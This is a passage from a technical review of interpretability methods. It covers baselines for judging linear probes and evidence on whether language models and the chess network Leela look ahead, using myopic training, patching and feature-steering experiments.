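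The test doesn't support this conclusion, because it would also remove a real representation of reasoning type. Suppose one coordinate of the activation were 1 for deduction, 0 for induction and −1 for abduction. The regression could predict this coordinate exactly from the source, and subtracting the prediction would leave zero for every problem. More generally, including the source among the predictors makes the average of r practically the same for all three datasets. Logistic regression can't learn to distinguish classes whose averages coincide, so the new probe was almost bound to fail whatever the activations contained.

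Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the test may remove real signal, and suggest subtracting only the effects of option count and answer length. They also tried steering between reasoning types. Their steering direction corrected 40% of wrong answers, compared with 31.7% for random directions, but they steered at most 15 problems. The experiment therefore doesn't establish whether Qwen represents types of reasoning, though it does show that the probe's original 100% score was no evidence of such representations. A better dataset would have problems of all three types from one source, in one format.

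Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, sets out a standard for such datasets. He studies probes meant to detect whether a benchmark's questions were in a model's training data by comparing them with questions the model can't have seen. Someone reading only the text should be unable to tell which set a question came from. Few benchmarks have a second set that meets this standard. Braun describes an earlier probe that reached an AUROC of 0.70 when the two sets dated from different periods, but only 0.52 to 0.54 when both came from the same dataset. Weaker memorisation may explain some of that difference, because the model in the second comparison had seen the questions only once or twice.

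### Measuring what the text gives away

When the data are already fixed, researchers can at least measure how far the text alone predicts the label. The floor and ceiling that Garg proposes put a probe's score on a scale:

U = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The denominator is the headroom, the most a probe could add to the simple description. U is 0 at the floor and 1 at the ceiling. The floor is measured with the original labels and without the network, unlike a control task, which still uses the network but changes the labels.

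For Othello, Garg's fullest simple description of a square records whether anyone has played there, who did and how long ago. It never works out which discs change colour. The ceiling is exactly 1, because the moves determine the board. For black, white and empty squares, the floor is 0.80 and a linear probe scores 0.74, so

U = (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30.

For "mine", "theirs" and empty squares, the floor is 0.81 and the linear probe scores about 0.985, so

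U = (0.985 − 0.81) / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 0.92.

A negative U means only that the probe scored below the floor, so it did worse than the simple description. Part of the shortfall here comes from comparing a linear probe with a floor set by a nonlinear classifier. With a linear classifier, the floor is 0.76 and U is −0.07. With either floor, the linear black-and-white probe provides no evidence that the network tracks changes of colour.

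The result also depends on how much information the floor includes:

| Information about each square | Floor, black/white | U, black/white | Floor, mine/theirs | U, mine/theirs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its position and the move number | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Also whether it was among the last four moves | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.96 |
| Also who played there and how long ago | 0.80 | −0.30 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

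The black-and-white probe looks moderately good against the weakest floor and worthless against the strongest, while the relative probe does well against all three. A researcher could make almost any probe look good by choosing a weak floor. Garg therefore recommends choosing the description before looking at the scores, or reporting several descriptions.

### Places, truth and users

The same method gives mixed results for three well-known claims about language models. For each claim, Garg set the floor with a text classifier that used sequences of letters or words in the input and was trained on the same examples as the probe. The ceiling, which is the score of the best possible system, is unknown, so Garg set it to 1. The resulting values of U are approximate. Setting the ceiling to 1 makes a positive U too low, while a better text classifier would raise the floor and reduce U.

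For Gurnee and Tegmark's places and dates, the description consists of the two- to four-letter sequences in each name. Some names, such as "Iowa's Dallas County", contain strong clues to the location.

| Dataset | Floor (R²) | U, Llama-2-7B | U, Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Places in the United States | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Places in New York City | 0.33 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
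| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

Spelling alone accounts for about two thirds of the original R² for places worldwide, but the probes also explain most of the variance that spelling doesn't. Llama therefore adds a lot of information beyond the letters in the name, though the results with static embeddings showed that richer word associations could supply much of it. In New York, the smaller model's probe scores below the spelling-only floor, and the larger model's 0.36 is within the floor's 95% interval of 0.29 to 0.37. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that larger models might form a map of the city, but a larger model might also just make better use of the boroughs and numbers that often appear in names there.

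The results for Marks and Tegmark's truth probes depend on whether the training and test statements share a topic. When both were number comparisons of the same kind, a text classifier was 99% accurate on "larger than" statements and 97% on "smaller than" ones. It can do this without any concept of truth, because few numbers in such a dataset can be larger than one in the nineties. That accuracy leaves a probe little room to do better on the same statements. But when the classifier was trained on both kinds of comparison and tested on statements about Spanish translations, it was only 49% accurate, compared with 97% for the probes. This gives a U of 0.94 and adds to the earlier evidence that the probes don't rely on wording specific to a topic.

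When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" ones, the text classifier got every statement wrong, because each cue now pointed to the opposite answer. In the same test, the probe on Llama-2-13B was right only 7% of the time, much as if it too had learned the wording, while the probe on Llama-2-70B was right 55% of the time. Garg doesn't calculate U when the floor is far below chance, because the accuracy of a text classifier that fails this badly doesn't measure how much the simple description could predict.

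The third claim is that chatbots build a model of their user. In 2024, Chen and colleagues trained probes on Llama-2-Chat-13B to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. In the role-played conversations they used, GPT-3.5 or Llama-2-Chat played a user with a given attribute. Their "reading" probes used activations after a prompt asking about the user, while their "control" probes, intended for steering, used activations at the end of the user's message.

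| Attribute | Text classifier | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The text classifier does about as well as the reading probes and slightly better than the control probes. The probes have so little room to improve on the text classifier that U becomes erratic. For age, the accuracies of the text classifier and the control probe differ by about two percentage points, yet U is −0.78, so the accuracies are more informative than U.

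Some of the cues were quirks of the model that wrote the conversations. When the text classifier was trained on GPT-3.5's role-plays and tested on Llama-2-Chat's, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90% on the three attributes with data from both models. That is still well above chance, so many of the cues don't depend on which model wrote the text.

### What a high floor leaves open

These results don't refute the claim that Llama models its users. A model has to infer a user's age from what the user writes, so conversations that reveal age to a text classifier also give the model the information it needs to represent age. A probe would score about 98% whether it read that representation or only detected telltale words, so these data can't distinguish the two cases. To tell them apart, researchers would need conversations in which the attribute follows from what the user says but the usual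 words are missing or misleading, such as a grandparent describing a child's homework in a child's vocabulary.

A score below the floor should not be treated as evidence that a network doesn't represent something. In Othello, the linear probe for whether each disc was black or white scored below the floor, even though the network represents almost perfectly who owns each disc.

Low scores on new data need similar care, because both floor and ceiling can move. In Garg's experiment on pooling studies, the target was the logarithm of

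S = Σᵢ 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²),

where σᵢ² is the sampling variance that study i reports and τ² is the hidden variance between the studies' true effects. If the sampling variances are large, headroom can shrink in two ways. S depends less on τ², so the reported variances alone predict it better and the floor rises. The studies' results also become too noisy to reveal τ², so the ceiling falls. Here the fall in the ceiling accounted for most of the loss, since the floor rose only from 0.01 to 0.09. A probe for τ² itself fell from an R² of 0.64 to 0.34, but its share of the headroom stayed at about 85%.

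The largest transformer's prediction error still rose, from 3% above that of an estimator given the true τ² to about twice that estimator's error. A stable U shows that the activations kept a similar share of the available information, but the transformer may have used it less well.

Less informative data also can't explain why the truth probes failed on negated statements. Adding "not" to a sentence about Paris doesn't make it any less certain whether the sentence is true, so the highest score a probe could reach stays the same.

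## Does decoding future tokens from a language model show that it plans?

Probes can also predict text that a language model has not written yet. Training usually rewards a model only for predicting the next token, so information about later tokens may look like a sign of planning. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) looked for such information in GPT-J-6B, an open model with six billion parameters. They used one token's activation at one layer to try to predict the next token and the three after it.

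Pal and colleagues used linear probes and a form of patching. For example, GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They took the activation at "in" and used it to replace the last activation of an unrelated prompt. If the model then produced "New York City", the activation must have carried that information. In the most successful version, the unrelated prompt consisted of ten vectors trained to bring out as much information as possible.

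This version predicted the token after next with more than 48% accuracy. The baseline, a bigram model based only on how often one token follows another, scored 20.1%. At layer 14, where the trained prompt did best, both kinds of linear probe scored about 25%, not much above the baseline. Accuracy was higher on more predictable text. It was 26% where GPT-J gave its next token a probability below 30%, and 95% where that probability was above 90%. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J's next token was correct, which favours predictable passages. Names of several tokens do not explain the result, though, because accuracy on them was slightly lower, at 44%.

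A single activation therefore contains information about later tokens, but a network that does not prepare for those tokens could produce the same result. Suppose a network's activation records only the most recent word, and the network uses this only to choose the next word. In the text it processes, "of" follows "nick" 95% of the time, and "time" follows "nick of" 98% of the time. A probe for the word after next will learn to predict "time" whenever the activation indicates "nick", and will be right about 93% of the time. The probe learned the phrase from its own training data, while the network computed nothing about "time".

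GPT-J's activations are much richer than this, but the same problem applies. To predict "New" after the sentence about Madison Square Garden, the model has to identify the city, which also determines that the next word is "York".

### Preparation or a by-product

*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) gives two explanations for such results. In pre-caching, the network computes something now because it will help with later tokens, even if it is irrelevant to the current prediction. In breadcrumbs, the features that best serve the current prediction also happen to help with later ones.

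The two explanations depend on different parts of the training signal. Let ℓⱼ be the loss at position j, and let θᵢ be the weights as the network uses them at position i. The weights are the same at every position, but treating them as separate copies shows where the gradient comes from:

gradient = Σᵢ Σⱼ≥ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂θᵢ.

The terms with j = i improve the prediction at the current position. The terms with j > i change the computation at position i to reduce the loss at a later position, which reads the earlier activations through attention. Only these terms reward pre-caching. Wu and colleagues remove them in what they call myopic training:

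1. Run the network normally, so that later positions can still read earlier activations.
2. When computing the gradient of each loss, treat the activations from earlier positions as constants. This removes every term with j > i.
3. Train one network in this way and an identical one normally.
4. Subtract the normal network's loss from the myopic network's loss.

The result is the myopia gap. The myopic network can still use breadcrumbs, so a small gap means that pre-caching adds little.

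To check that transformers can learn to pre-cache, Wu and colleagues designed a task that requires it. At each position n, a two-layer transformer receives a random number xₙ and a switch zₙ, which is 1 with probability p. It has to output

yₙ = xₙ if zₙ = 0, and yₙ = sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀) if zₙ = 1.

The network never needs sin(10xₙ) at position n, but may need it at any of the next ten positions. The easy solution is to compute one sine per position in the first layer and add ten of them in the second. Without this pre-caching, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once. The table gives the loss divided by p, which is 1.26 for a network that always outputs zero.

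| Training | p = 0.01 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.3 | p = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.096 | 0.016 | 0.0030 | 0.0074 |
| Myopic | 1.10 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 1.26 |

At p = 0.01, about 90% of the sines are never useful (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), yet the normally trained network computes them. Linear probes could decode each position's own sine after the first layer. The probes could not have computed the sine from xₙ, because xₙ and sin(10xₙ) have almost no linear correlation.

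This is clear evidence of pre-caching, but it isn't planning in the ordinary sense. The later inputs are random, so the network computes information for later positions without predicting what will appear there. Evidence of pre-caching therefore doesn't show that a model has chosen its later words.

On ordinary text, pre-caching mattered much less. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters from scratch on sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training and 5.33 for a version that could not read earlier positions at all. The myopic model thus achieved 94% of the 2.05 reduction in loss that came from reading context. In another test, they trained a new network to predict the next token while reading the normal model's activations for all earlier positions. Its training did not reward preparing for later tokens, yet its loss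 was only 0.02 lower than the normal model's. Any preparation for later tokens therefore does very little harm to the normal model's next-token predictions.

Across Pythia models ranging from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap grew with model size. Wu and colleagues conclude that larger models plan in a way that small ones cannot. This evidence is weaker than the GPT-2 result because the Pythia experiments started from checkpoints that had already been trained normally. A larger gap could mean that larger models benefit more from pre-caching, or that they need longer to adapt when training no longer rewards it.

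### Which features predict later tokens?

The myopia gap measures pre-caching across a whole network. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, ask which part of the training signal produced a particular feature, by which they mean a direction in the activations at a given layer and position. They distinguish three sources:

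- Direct learning: the feature helps predict the next token.
- Pre-caching: the feature helps later positions, which read it through attention.
- Circuit sharing: the network learns to compute the feature for use at other positions, and computes it here too because the weights are the same everywhere.

To separate these sources, they block the gradient at one activation. The part this removes from the gradient of the next-token loss is direct, and the part it removes from the gradients of later losses is pre-cached. The remaining gradient is shared. They then retrain the network on the same data in the same order and measure how far each part of each update moves the feature towards its final form.

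In an Othello network, direct learning had no detectable effect on how the network represented squares that make no difference to which moves are legal next, but pre-caching and circuit sharing both helped the network represent them. This explains why a network trained only to predict the next move represents such squares at all, and why probes decode them less accurately than squares that affect the next move.

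In very small language models trained on children's stories, myopic training raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29. This is a far larger increase than the 0.12 in GPT-2, so the effect depends on more than a model's size. But probes for parts of speech and grammatical relations did about equally well on the normal and myopic models, so simple syntax evidently doesn't need pre-caching.

Retraining a large model is too expensive, so for Gemma 2 2B Rofin and colleagues used an approximation. They took features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many directions of which only a few are active at once. They removed one feature at a token where it was active and measured how much the model's predictions changed:

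Q = (total change in predictions for later tokens) / (change in the prediction for the next token).

If removing a feature changes the next prediction by 0.1 and later ones by 0.3 in total, Q is 3. A high Q suggests that the feature arose more from pre-caching than from direct learning. They also trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead, and measured how closely each feature's direction matched the directions these maps relied on most.

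Features with a higher Q tended to match less well at every distance, whereas they should have matched best if pre-caching were the source of such predictions. Rofin and colleagues take this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Features that help with the next token often concern the topic or the current phrase, which also make certain later tokens likely. Features with an unusually high or low Q were more often related to code and other formal structure. Computation at a later position may depend on which bracket is still open, for example, but that is little help in predicting which word comes two places later.

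The result concerns averages over ordinary text. A linear map fitted to such text could miss rare or complicated planning, such as choosing a rhyme before writing the line or looking ahead in chess. Q also describes the finished model rather than its training history.

### Futures that the prompt determines

When a model always picks its most probable token, the prompt determines the response, whether or not the model plans. Probes for later text therefore also need to be compared with a baseline that predicts that text from the prompt's text alone.

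*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) avoids training a probe for each target. The researchers compress all the prompt's activations, except those in the last layer, into a single code from a limited set. They also assign a code to each last-layer activation from which the model produces a later token. By counting how often codes occur together, they estimate the mutual information between the prompt's activations and each of these last-layer activations. They use this estimate only for comparisons within a task, not as a direct measure of planning.

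In a task where models continued sentences from an artificial grammar, the mutual information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens. In a path-finding task, it stayed high for later steps, and on short paths it was higher for the second node after the start than for the first. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, but also that the edges in the prompt leave less uncertainty about the later node.

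A small graph shows how that could happen. Suppose the prompt lists the edges 6–9, 8–2, 1–5, 1–6 and 5–8, and asks for a path from 1 to 2. The answer is 1, 5, 8, 2. The node before the goal, 8, is the only one listed beside 2, but the first step requires a choice between 5 and 6. A summary of the prompt that recorded only the goal's neighbours would share more information with the node before the goal than with the first step, without any search. The problem remains even without a trained probe, because both codes depend on the same prompt. Compressing the prompt's text in the same way would provide a baseline.

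Another experiment by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues partly controls for the prompt. Each graph contained two correct paths and one decoy. They measured how much information the prompt's activations shared with the correct path the model did not take, and compared this with the information shared with the decoy. With ordinary training, the ratio of the first to the second was 7.60 on short paths and 1.45 on long ones. The activations therefore distinguish a path that reaches the goal from one that doesn't, but they could do so without the model considering the unused path as an option.

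*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (2025) trains probes on a prompt's activations to predict attributes of the whole response, such as its length, before the model has written anything, and treats non-trivial predictions as evidence of planning. But the probe may be predicting length from the type of request, since a request for the capital of Peru usually gets a short answer and a request for an essay gets a long one. A text classifier trained on the same prompts would show how much of the probe's success comes from such differences. If the model samples its tokens at random, the same prompt can also produce responses of different lengths, and because the prompt's activations are identical each time, the probe can predict only what is typical. A better test would use prompts for which the classifier predicts equal lengths but the model reliably writes responses of different lengths.

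### Reconstructing the path not taken

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) proposes checking whether a decoder could reconstruct its target from the prompt, the model's choice or the representations of the candidate answers. In Sion's experiments, Gemma 4 31B reads the rules of a small graph with two branches, A and B, and chooses the one with the better reward. Linear probes on the model's activation just before the answer predicted the choice with 97% to 100% accuracy, depending on the layer. This is hardly evidence of planning, because the model computes its answer from that activation. Sion was more interested in whether the activation also represents the rejected branch.

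His original target was the final state of the rejected branch, but he dropped it because it was always the state with the lowest reward printed in the prompt. He replaced it with the state two steps along that branch. The probe had to pick this state from six candidates in both graphs of a related pair. It succeeded in 2.0% of 293 pairs, about the rate expected from guessing, while a baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice succeeded in 19.5%. The probe's failure is little evidence about Gemma, because the probe, which represented each candidate by a fixed vector for its name, could not reliably identify even states named in the prompt.

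When Sion represented the candidates by their activations in the prompt instead, success rose to 68.8% on development data. But only two states lay two steps from the start, one on each branch. A control that first identified the state on the chosen branch and then picked the other one scored 81.8%, so the probe could have found the rejected state by elimination.

To prevent this, Sion gave the rejected branch two continuations, only one of which led to a reward, and made pairs of graphs in which the two continuations swapped roles. The model's choice and the candidates' activations were identical within each pair, so a decoder that used only these would give the same answer for both graphs and be right for exactly one, an accuracy of 50%. The probe scored 52.1%, which is not significantly better, although it identified the rewarded continuation on the chosen branch 75.6% of the time.

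The probe did better, at 70.3%, when the differing rules came earlier in the prompt, so that the candidates' activations could differ too. A decoder using only those activations scored 44.5%, so the activation before the answer seems to have contributed something. Sion made this comparison after seeing the results, and for only one model. Even if the finding were reliable, it would not show that Gemma imagines the rejected path, because the same information could come from tracing the rules backwards from the reward.

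## What evidence beyond decoding shows that a network looks ahead?

A network looks ahead if it represents a later step and that representation changes what it does now. A probe can establish only that the representation exists. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets two causal conditions for planning in language models. The first is forward planning, in which a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for the later one.

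When completing the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops it from writing "Austin" later, that would be forward planning. But the model would write "is" whatever the capital was, so it has probably not planned backwards from "Austin" to choose "is". After "Someone who handles financial records is", however, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on whether "accountant" comes next.

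The first condition can fail even when a probe succeeds. Hanna and Ameisen repeated an experiment from *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, in which a model reads the first sentence of a story and adds one that introduces a new animal. A probe on Llama-3-8B's activations at the last token of the prompt predicted which of four animals would appear, with an F1 score of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. Hanna and Ameisen then replaced that token's activations, at all layers, with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. Across the models they tested, the new animal appeared in fewer than 10% of cases, and the original one usually still appeared. The models evidently relied little on the information at the position the probe read, and may have computed the animal from the rest of the prompt, which was unchanged.

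### A chess move two turns ahead

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested whether the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero looks ahead. The engine normally combines this network with a search program, but they used the network alone. The network is a 15-layer transformer with one activation per square at each layer. It receives the position directly, unlike the networks that had to reconstruct a board from a list of moves, and gives every legal move a probability in a single pass.

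Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles from the chess site Lichess, each with a single winning first move and a known best continuation. In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a black pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. Counting each player's turn as one move, the rook's move is the third move. They kept only puzzles where Leela gave each of the winning side's moves a probability of at least 50%, while a much weaker network gave none of them more than 10%. The weaker network also had to give the opponent's reply at least 50%, which favoured forced lines. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5% of the original set.

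For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a pawn, that spoiled the winning move in Leela's assessment but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched one square's activation from the changed board into Leela's run on the original board, and measured how far the log odds of the winning first move fell:

log odds = log[p / (1 − p)].

At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands (h4 in the example) lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, excluding the first move's target and the square that had been changed, averaged only 0.55.

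Leela's first move therefore depends on information at a square that matters two turns later. But h4 could also matter for a simpler reason, such as being a weak point near the enemy king. Two experiments make this less likely. In one, the researchers studied attention heads, the units within an attention module that move information separately. Some of Leela's heads connect squares that a particular piece could travel between. The researchers blocked the heads for the piece making the third move from carrying information out of that move's target square, except to the square the piece came from. In lines that continued beyond the third move, this lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect. Leela seems to compute what the piece would do on a square it has not yet reached.

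The other experiment tests an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's. This head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, and had a far larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together. This is the most direct evidence that the later move influences the present one, although the effect was smaller in the remaining puzzles.

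Jenner and colleagues modelled their probe on this connection. Given the first move's target t₁, it scores every square y as a possible target for the third move:

score(y) = (U h_y) · (V h_t₁),

where h is the activation at a square and U and V are learned matrices. The probe picked the right square 92% of the time after layer 12, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights. The random network is a weak baseline, because a simple description of the position might also predict many third moves. The selection of puzzles offers some reassurance, since the weaker network gave the third move at most 10% even when it saw the position in which that move was due.

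The selection also limits the evidence of lookahead to difficult positions with forced lines that Leela solves, so the result doesn't show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the selected puzzles, up from 47% before the easy ones were removed, mainly because many hard puzzles begin with a sacrifice. In the other 17%, effects were generally much weaker, and removing the single connection in layer 12 did less damage than removing the head's other weights.

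### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves and grouped puzzles by which moves land on the same square. Patching the fifth move's square had a strong effect in puzzles where the first two moves share a square and the next two share another, but hardly any effect where the fourth and fifth moves share a square. The head in layer 12 carried information back from the fifth move in some groups, and this head mattered more when the line ended in checkmate. Leela therefore seems to use the same mechanism to look different distances ahead, but only for certain patterns of moves.

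The probe's accuracy fell for moves further ahead. For the seventh move, it was only slightly better than on a random network, and patching that move's square had a small effect. Cruz concludes that Leela considers moves up to the seventh, but the evidence for the fifth is much stronger.

Probes found the target squares of the opponent's moves, the second and fourth in the sequence, with high accuracy, but patching those squares had no significant direct effect in any group where they were distinct from the player's. Jenner and colleagues had seen the same for the second move and suggested that Leela would rate the winning first move just as highly without information about the opponent's best reply. The information could also affect the choice indirectly, in a way that patching one square at a time would miss.

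Cruz also selected 609 puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. We would expect this if Leela considers both lines, but a move's probability also rises whenever a rival's falls. The result therefore shows that each first move depends on its own continuation, but it doesn't show that Leela compares where the two lines lead.

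Cruz acknowledges that Leela may be using sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning. For example, it might recognise a familiar sacrifice and checkmate as a single pattern. That would still meet the causal standard if the pattern included the later move and the choice of first move depended on that later move, but it would not show that Leela searches through possible moves.

Researchers have also looked for plans in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) report in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* that Bush and colleagues (2025) found that a Sokoban agent's activations encode the sequence of box moves needed to solve the puzzle. Decoding the sequence satisfies the first part of the standard. The causal test is to write a different route into the activations and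 see whether the agent pushes the boxes along it.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Writing a rhyming line is easier if the rhyming word is chosen before the words that lead up to it. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and "had to grab it". According to Nainani and colleagues, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model wrote the second line, which normally ended with "like a starving rabbit". When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line ended with "a powerful habit". The change affected the words before the rhyme too, which suggests that the model planned the rhyme in advance and worked backward from it to choose the earlier words.

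Nainani and colleagues gave the same first line to Gemma-2-2B, an open model with two billion parameters, which completed the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted a feature as part of a plan only if its direction promoted a later token and subtracting that direction changed the next token, changed at least one token in between, and removed the later token. No feature met all these conditions. The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, so Gemma apparently didn't choose its rhyme until then. This compares two models on one couplet, but it shows that a good rhyme is not evidence that a model planned it.

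Hanna and Ameisen found good evidence of forward planning in tests of five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on 985 first lines of couplets. At the end of the first line, they weakened the features for its rhyme sound and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models then ended the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time; they normally rhymed correctly about 60% of the time.

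To test for backward planning, they removed the last word from the original and edited second lines, then had the steered model supply it. The model was about equally likely to produce the new rhyme after either version. The edit had changed the earlier words, and in the larger models it did so more than random sampling, but the new words did not lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original ones. A change in the intermediate words is therefore weaker evidence of backward planning than it appears, and Nainani and colleagues' criteria require nothing more of those words.

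A model can also rhyme without storing anything at the line break, because it can attend to the end of the first line when it needs the rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested this in three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, probes predicted the coming rhyme word much better from the line break than from the tokens after it. They then patched in activations from a prompt whose first line ended differently, for example with "fear" instead of "fright". The table shows how often the second line took the new rhyme when they patched every layer at one position.

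| Model | Patch at the first line's last word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the rhyme information at the line break. Model size alone can't explain this, since Llama is much larger. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads that copy information from the first line's last word to the line break. Changing only what passed through those heads produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, while patching the whole activation at the best layer did so 63% of the time. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts.

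Even Gemma-3-27B may store only a rhyme sound at the line break, not a chosen word, because the experiment measured how the line ended and not whether the words before the rhyme prepared for it. Ma and Rui report that Maar and colleagues (2026) also found that most open models with up to 30 billion parameters rely on the first line's last word.

### Articles and code

The best evidence of backward planning in Qwen-3 covers a much shorter distance. In the "accountant" example, Hanna and Ameisen found features for the coming noun that were active before the model chose its article. Removing these features made "an" less likely in cases where the model had correctly chosen it. Where the model had failed to choose "an", multiplying them by five made it more likely, but multiplying random features did not help. Neither edit to the noun features had much effect when the correct article was "a",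 which the models favoured by default. Only the 14-billion-parameter model consistently chose "an" when it should, while the two smallest always chose "a".

The noun features work partly through other features that promote the article. When the researchers repeated the edits while holding the model's other features fixed, the effects became much weaker, which would not happen if the noun features only promoted "an" directly because the two often occur together. The model might also treat "an accountant" as a single phrase, but that explanation is less plausible for another task, in which the model subtracts two numbers and has to write "there is" if one dog remains. Small models could do the subtraction but still wrote "there are 1 dog", so they did not use the result when choosing the verb.

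Nainani and colleagues looked for planning in 60 short Python problems that Gemma-2-2B had solved. They classified 13 as planned, 11 as improvised and 36 as neither. In one planned case, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second entry, which requires a comma followed by an instruction containing the index 1. A feature promoting "1" was active before the model wrote the comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and "1" never appeared.

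This example is less conclusive than it looks, because any edit that made the model close the bracket would also have removed the "1". The claim of planning depends on the feature representing the index, and Nainani and colleagues acknowledge that some features that passed their criteria promoted mostly unrelated tokens. In a more convincing case, the version of Gemma without instruction tuning wrote a wrong formula containing a minus sign on a problem about tetrahedral numbers. Suppressing features that promoted the minus sign before the model reached it made the model write the correct formula, which an edit that merely disrupted the model would be unlikely to do.

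### What the interventions changed

The cases differ most in whether an edit to the future step affected what came before it.

| Network and future step | Found in advance? | Intervention | Effect on the earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela, third move | Yes, 92% accuracy | Patched its target square | Winning first move much less likely |
| Leela, seventh move | Barely | Patched its target square | Small |
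| Claude 3.5 Haiku, rhyme | Yes, from active features | Suppressed "rabbit" | Wording before the rhyme changed |
| Qwen-3 14B, "accountant" | Yes, from active features | Removed or strengthened the noun | "An" less or more likely |
| Qwen-3 14B, rhyme | Yes, from active features | Substituted another sound | Wording changed but didn't suit the new rhyme better |
| Gemma-3-27B, rhyme | Yes, by a probe | Patched the line break | Not measured, though the rhyme changed |
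| Llama-3.1-70B, rhyme | Yes, by a probe | Patched the line break | Not measured, and the rhyme rarely changed |

The results for Leela's third move and for "accountant" are the easiest to interpret, because the rules of chess and grammar determine which earlier choice fits the future step. Many different phrases can lead up to "rabbit", so a change in the wording before it could be a side effect of the edit.

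The Leela experiments have a different weakness. They mostly removed information about the right continuation, which made the right first move less likely. A stronger test would write a different third move into the activations and check whether Leela then chose the first move that prepares for it.

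## How can one tell whether a model uses what a probe decodes?

For most properties that probes decode, no rules as definite as those of chess determine how the output should change after an edit. For example, it is hard to say in advance what a network should output if it got the tense of a verb wrong. Researchers have therefore often used cruder tests. They train a network on a task where the property can't help and check whether a probe still finds it, or they remove the property from a trained network's activations and measure how much the network's performance drops.

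### Properties that can't help

Ravichander and colleagues trained networks to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For one dataset, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense (69,652 of 392,702 training pairs), so tense couldn't help the network choose an answer. They built similar datasets with only singular subjects or only singular objects, and trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary pairs.

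The probes then classified separate sentences that included both tenses, or both singular and plural nouns, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy. The words that carried the property differed between the probes' training and test data, so memorising them would not have helped.

| Network | Property | Probe accuracy, ordinary pairs | Probe accuracy, property held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
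| Summed word vectors | Tense | 82.4% | 82.2% |
| Summed word vectors | Subject number | 76.6% | 75.7% |
| Summed word vectors | Object number | 75.5% | 74.4% |
| Recurrent, last state | Tense | 80.4% | 78.4% |
| Recurrent, last state | Subject number | 81.5% | 78.9% |
| Recurrent, last state | Object number | 72.7% | 72.8% |

Much of this information came from the static word embeddings the networks started with. When the simpler network started with random word vectors instead, probe accuracy for tense fell to about 61%, whether or not tense varied in the training pairs.

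A network can also keep information that is pure noise. In one small artificial task, a network had to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, a or b, and the researchers inserted a c into a random half of the strings. The c was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could detect it well above chance. Probes did worse on networks with smaller activations, perhaps because these have less room for irrelevant information.

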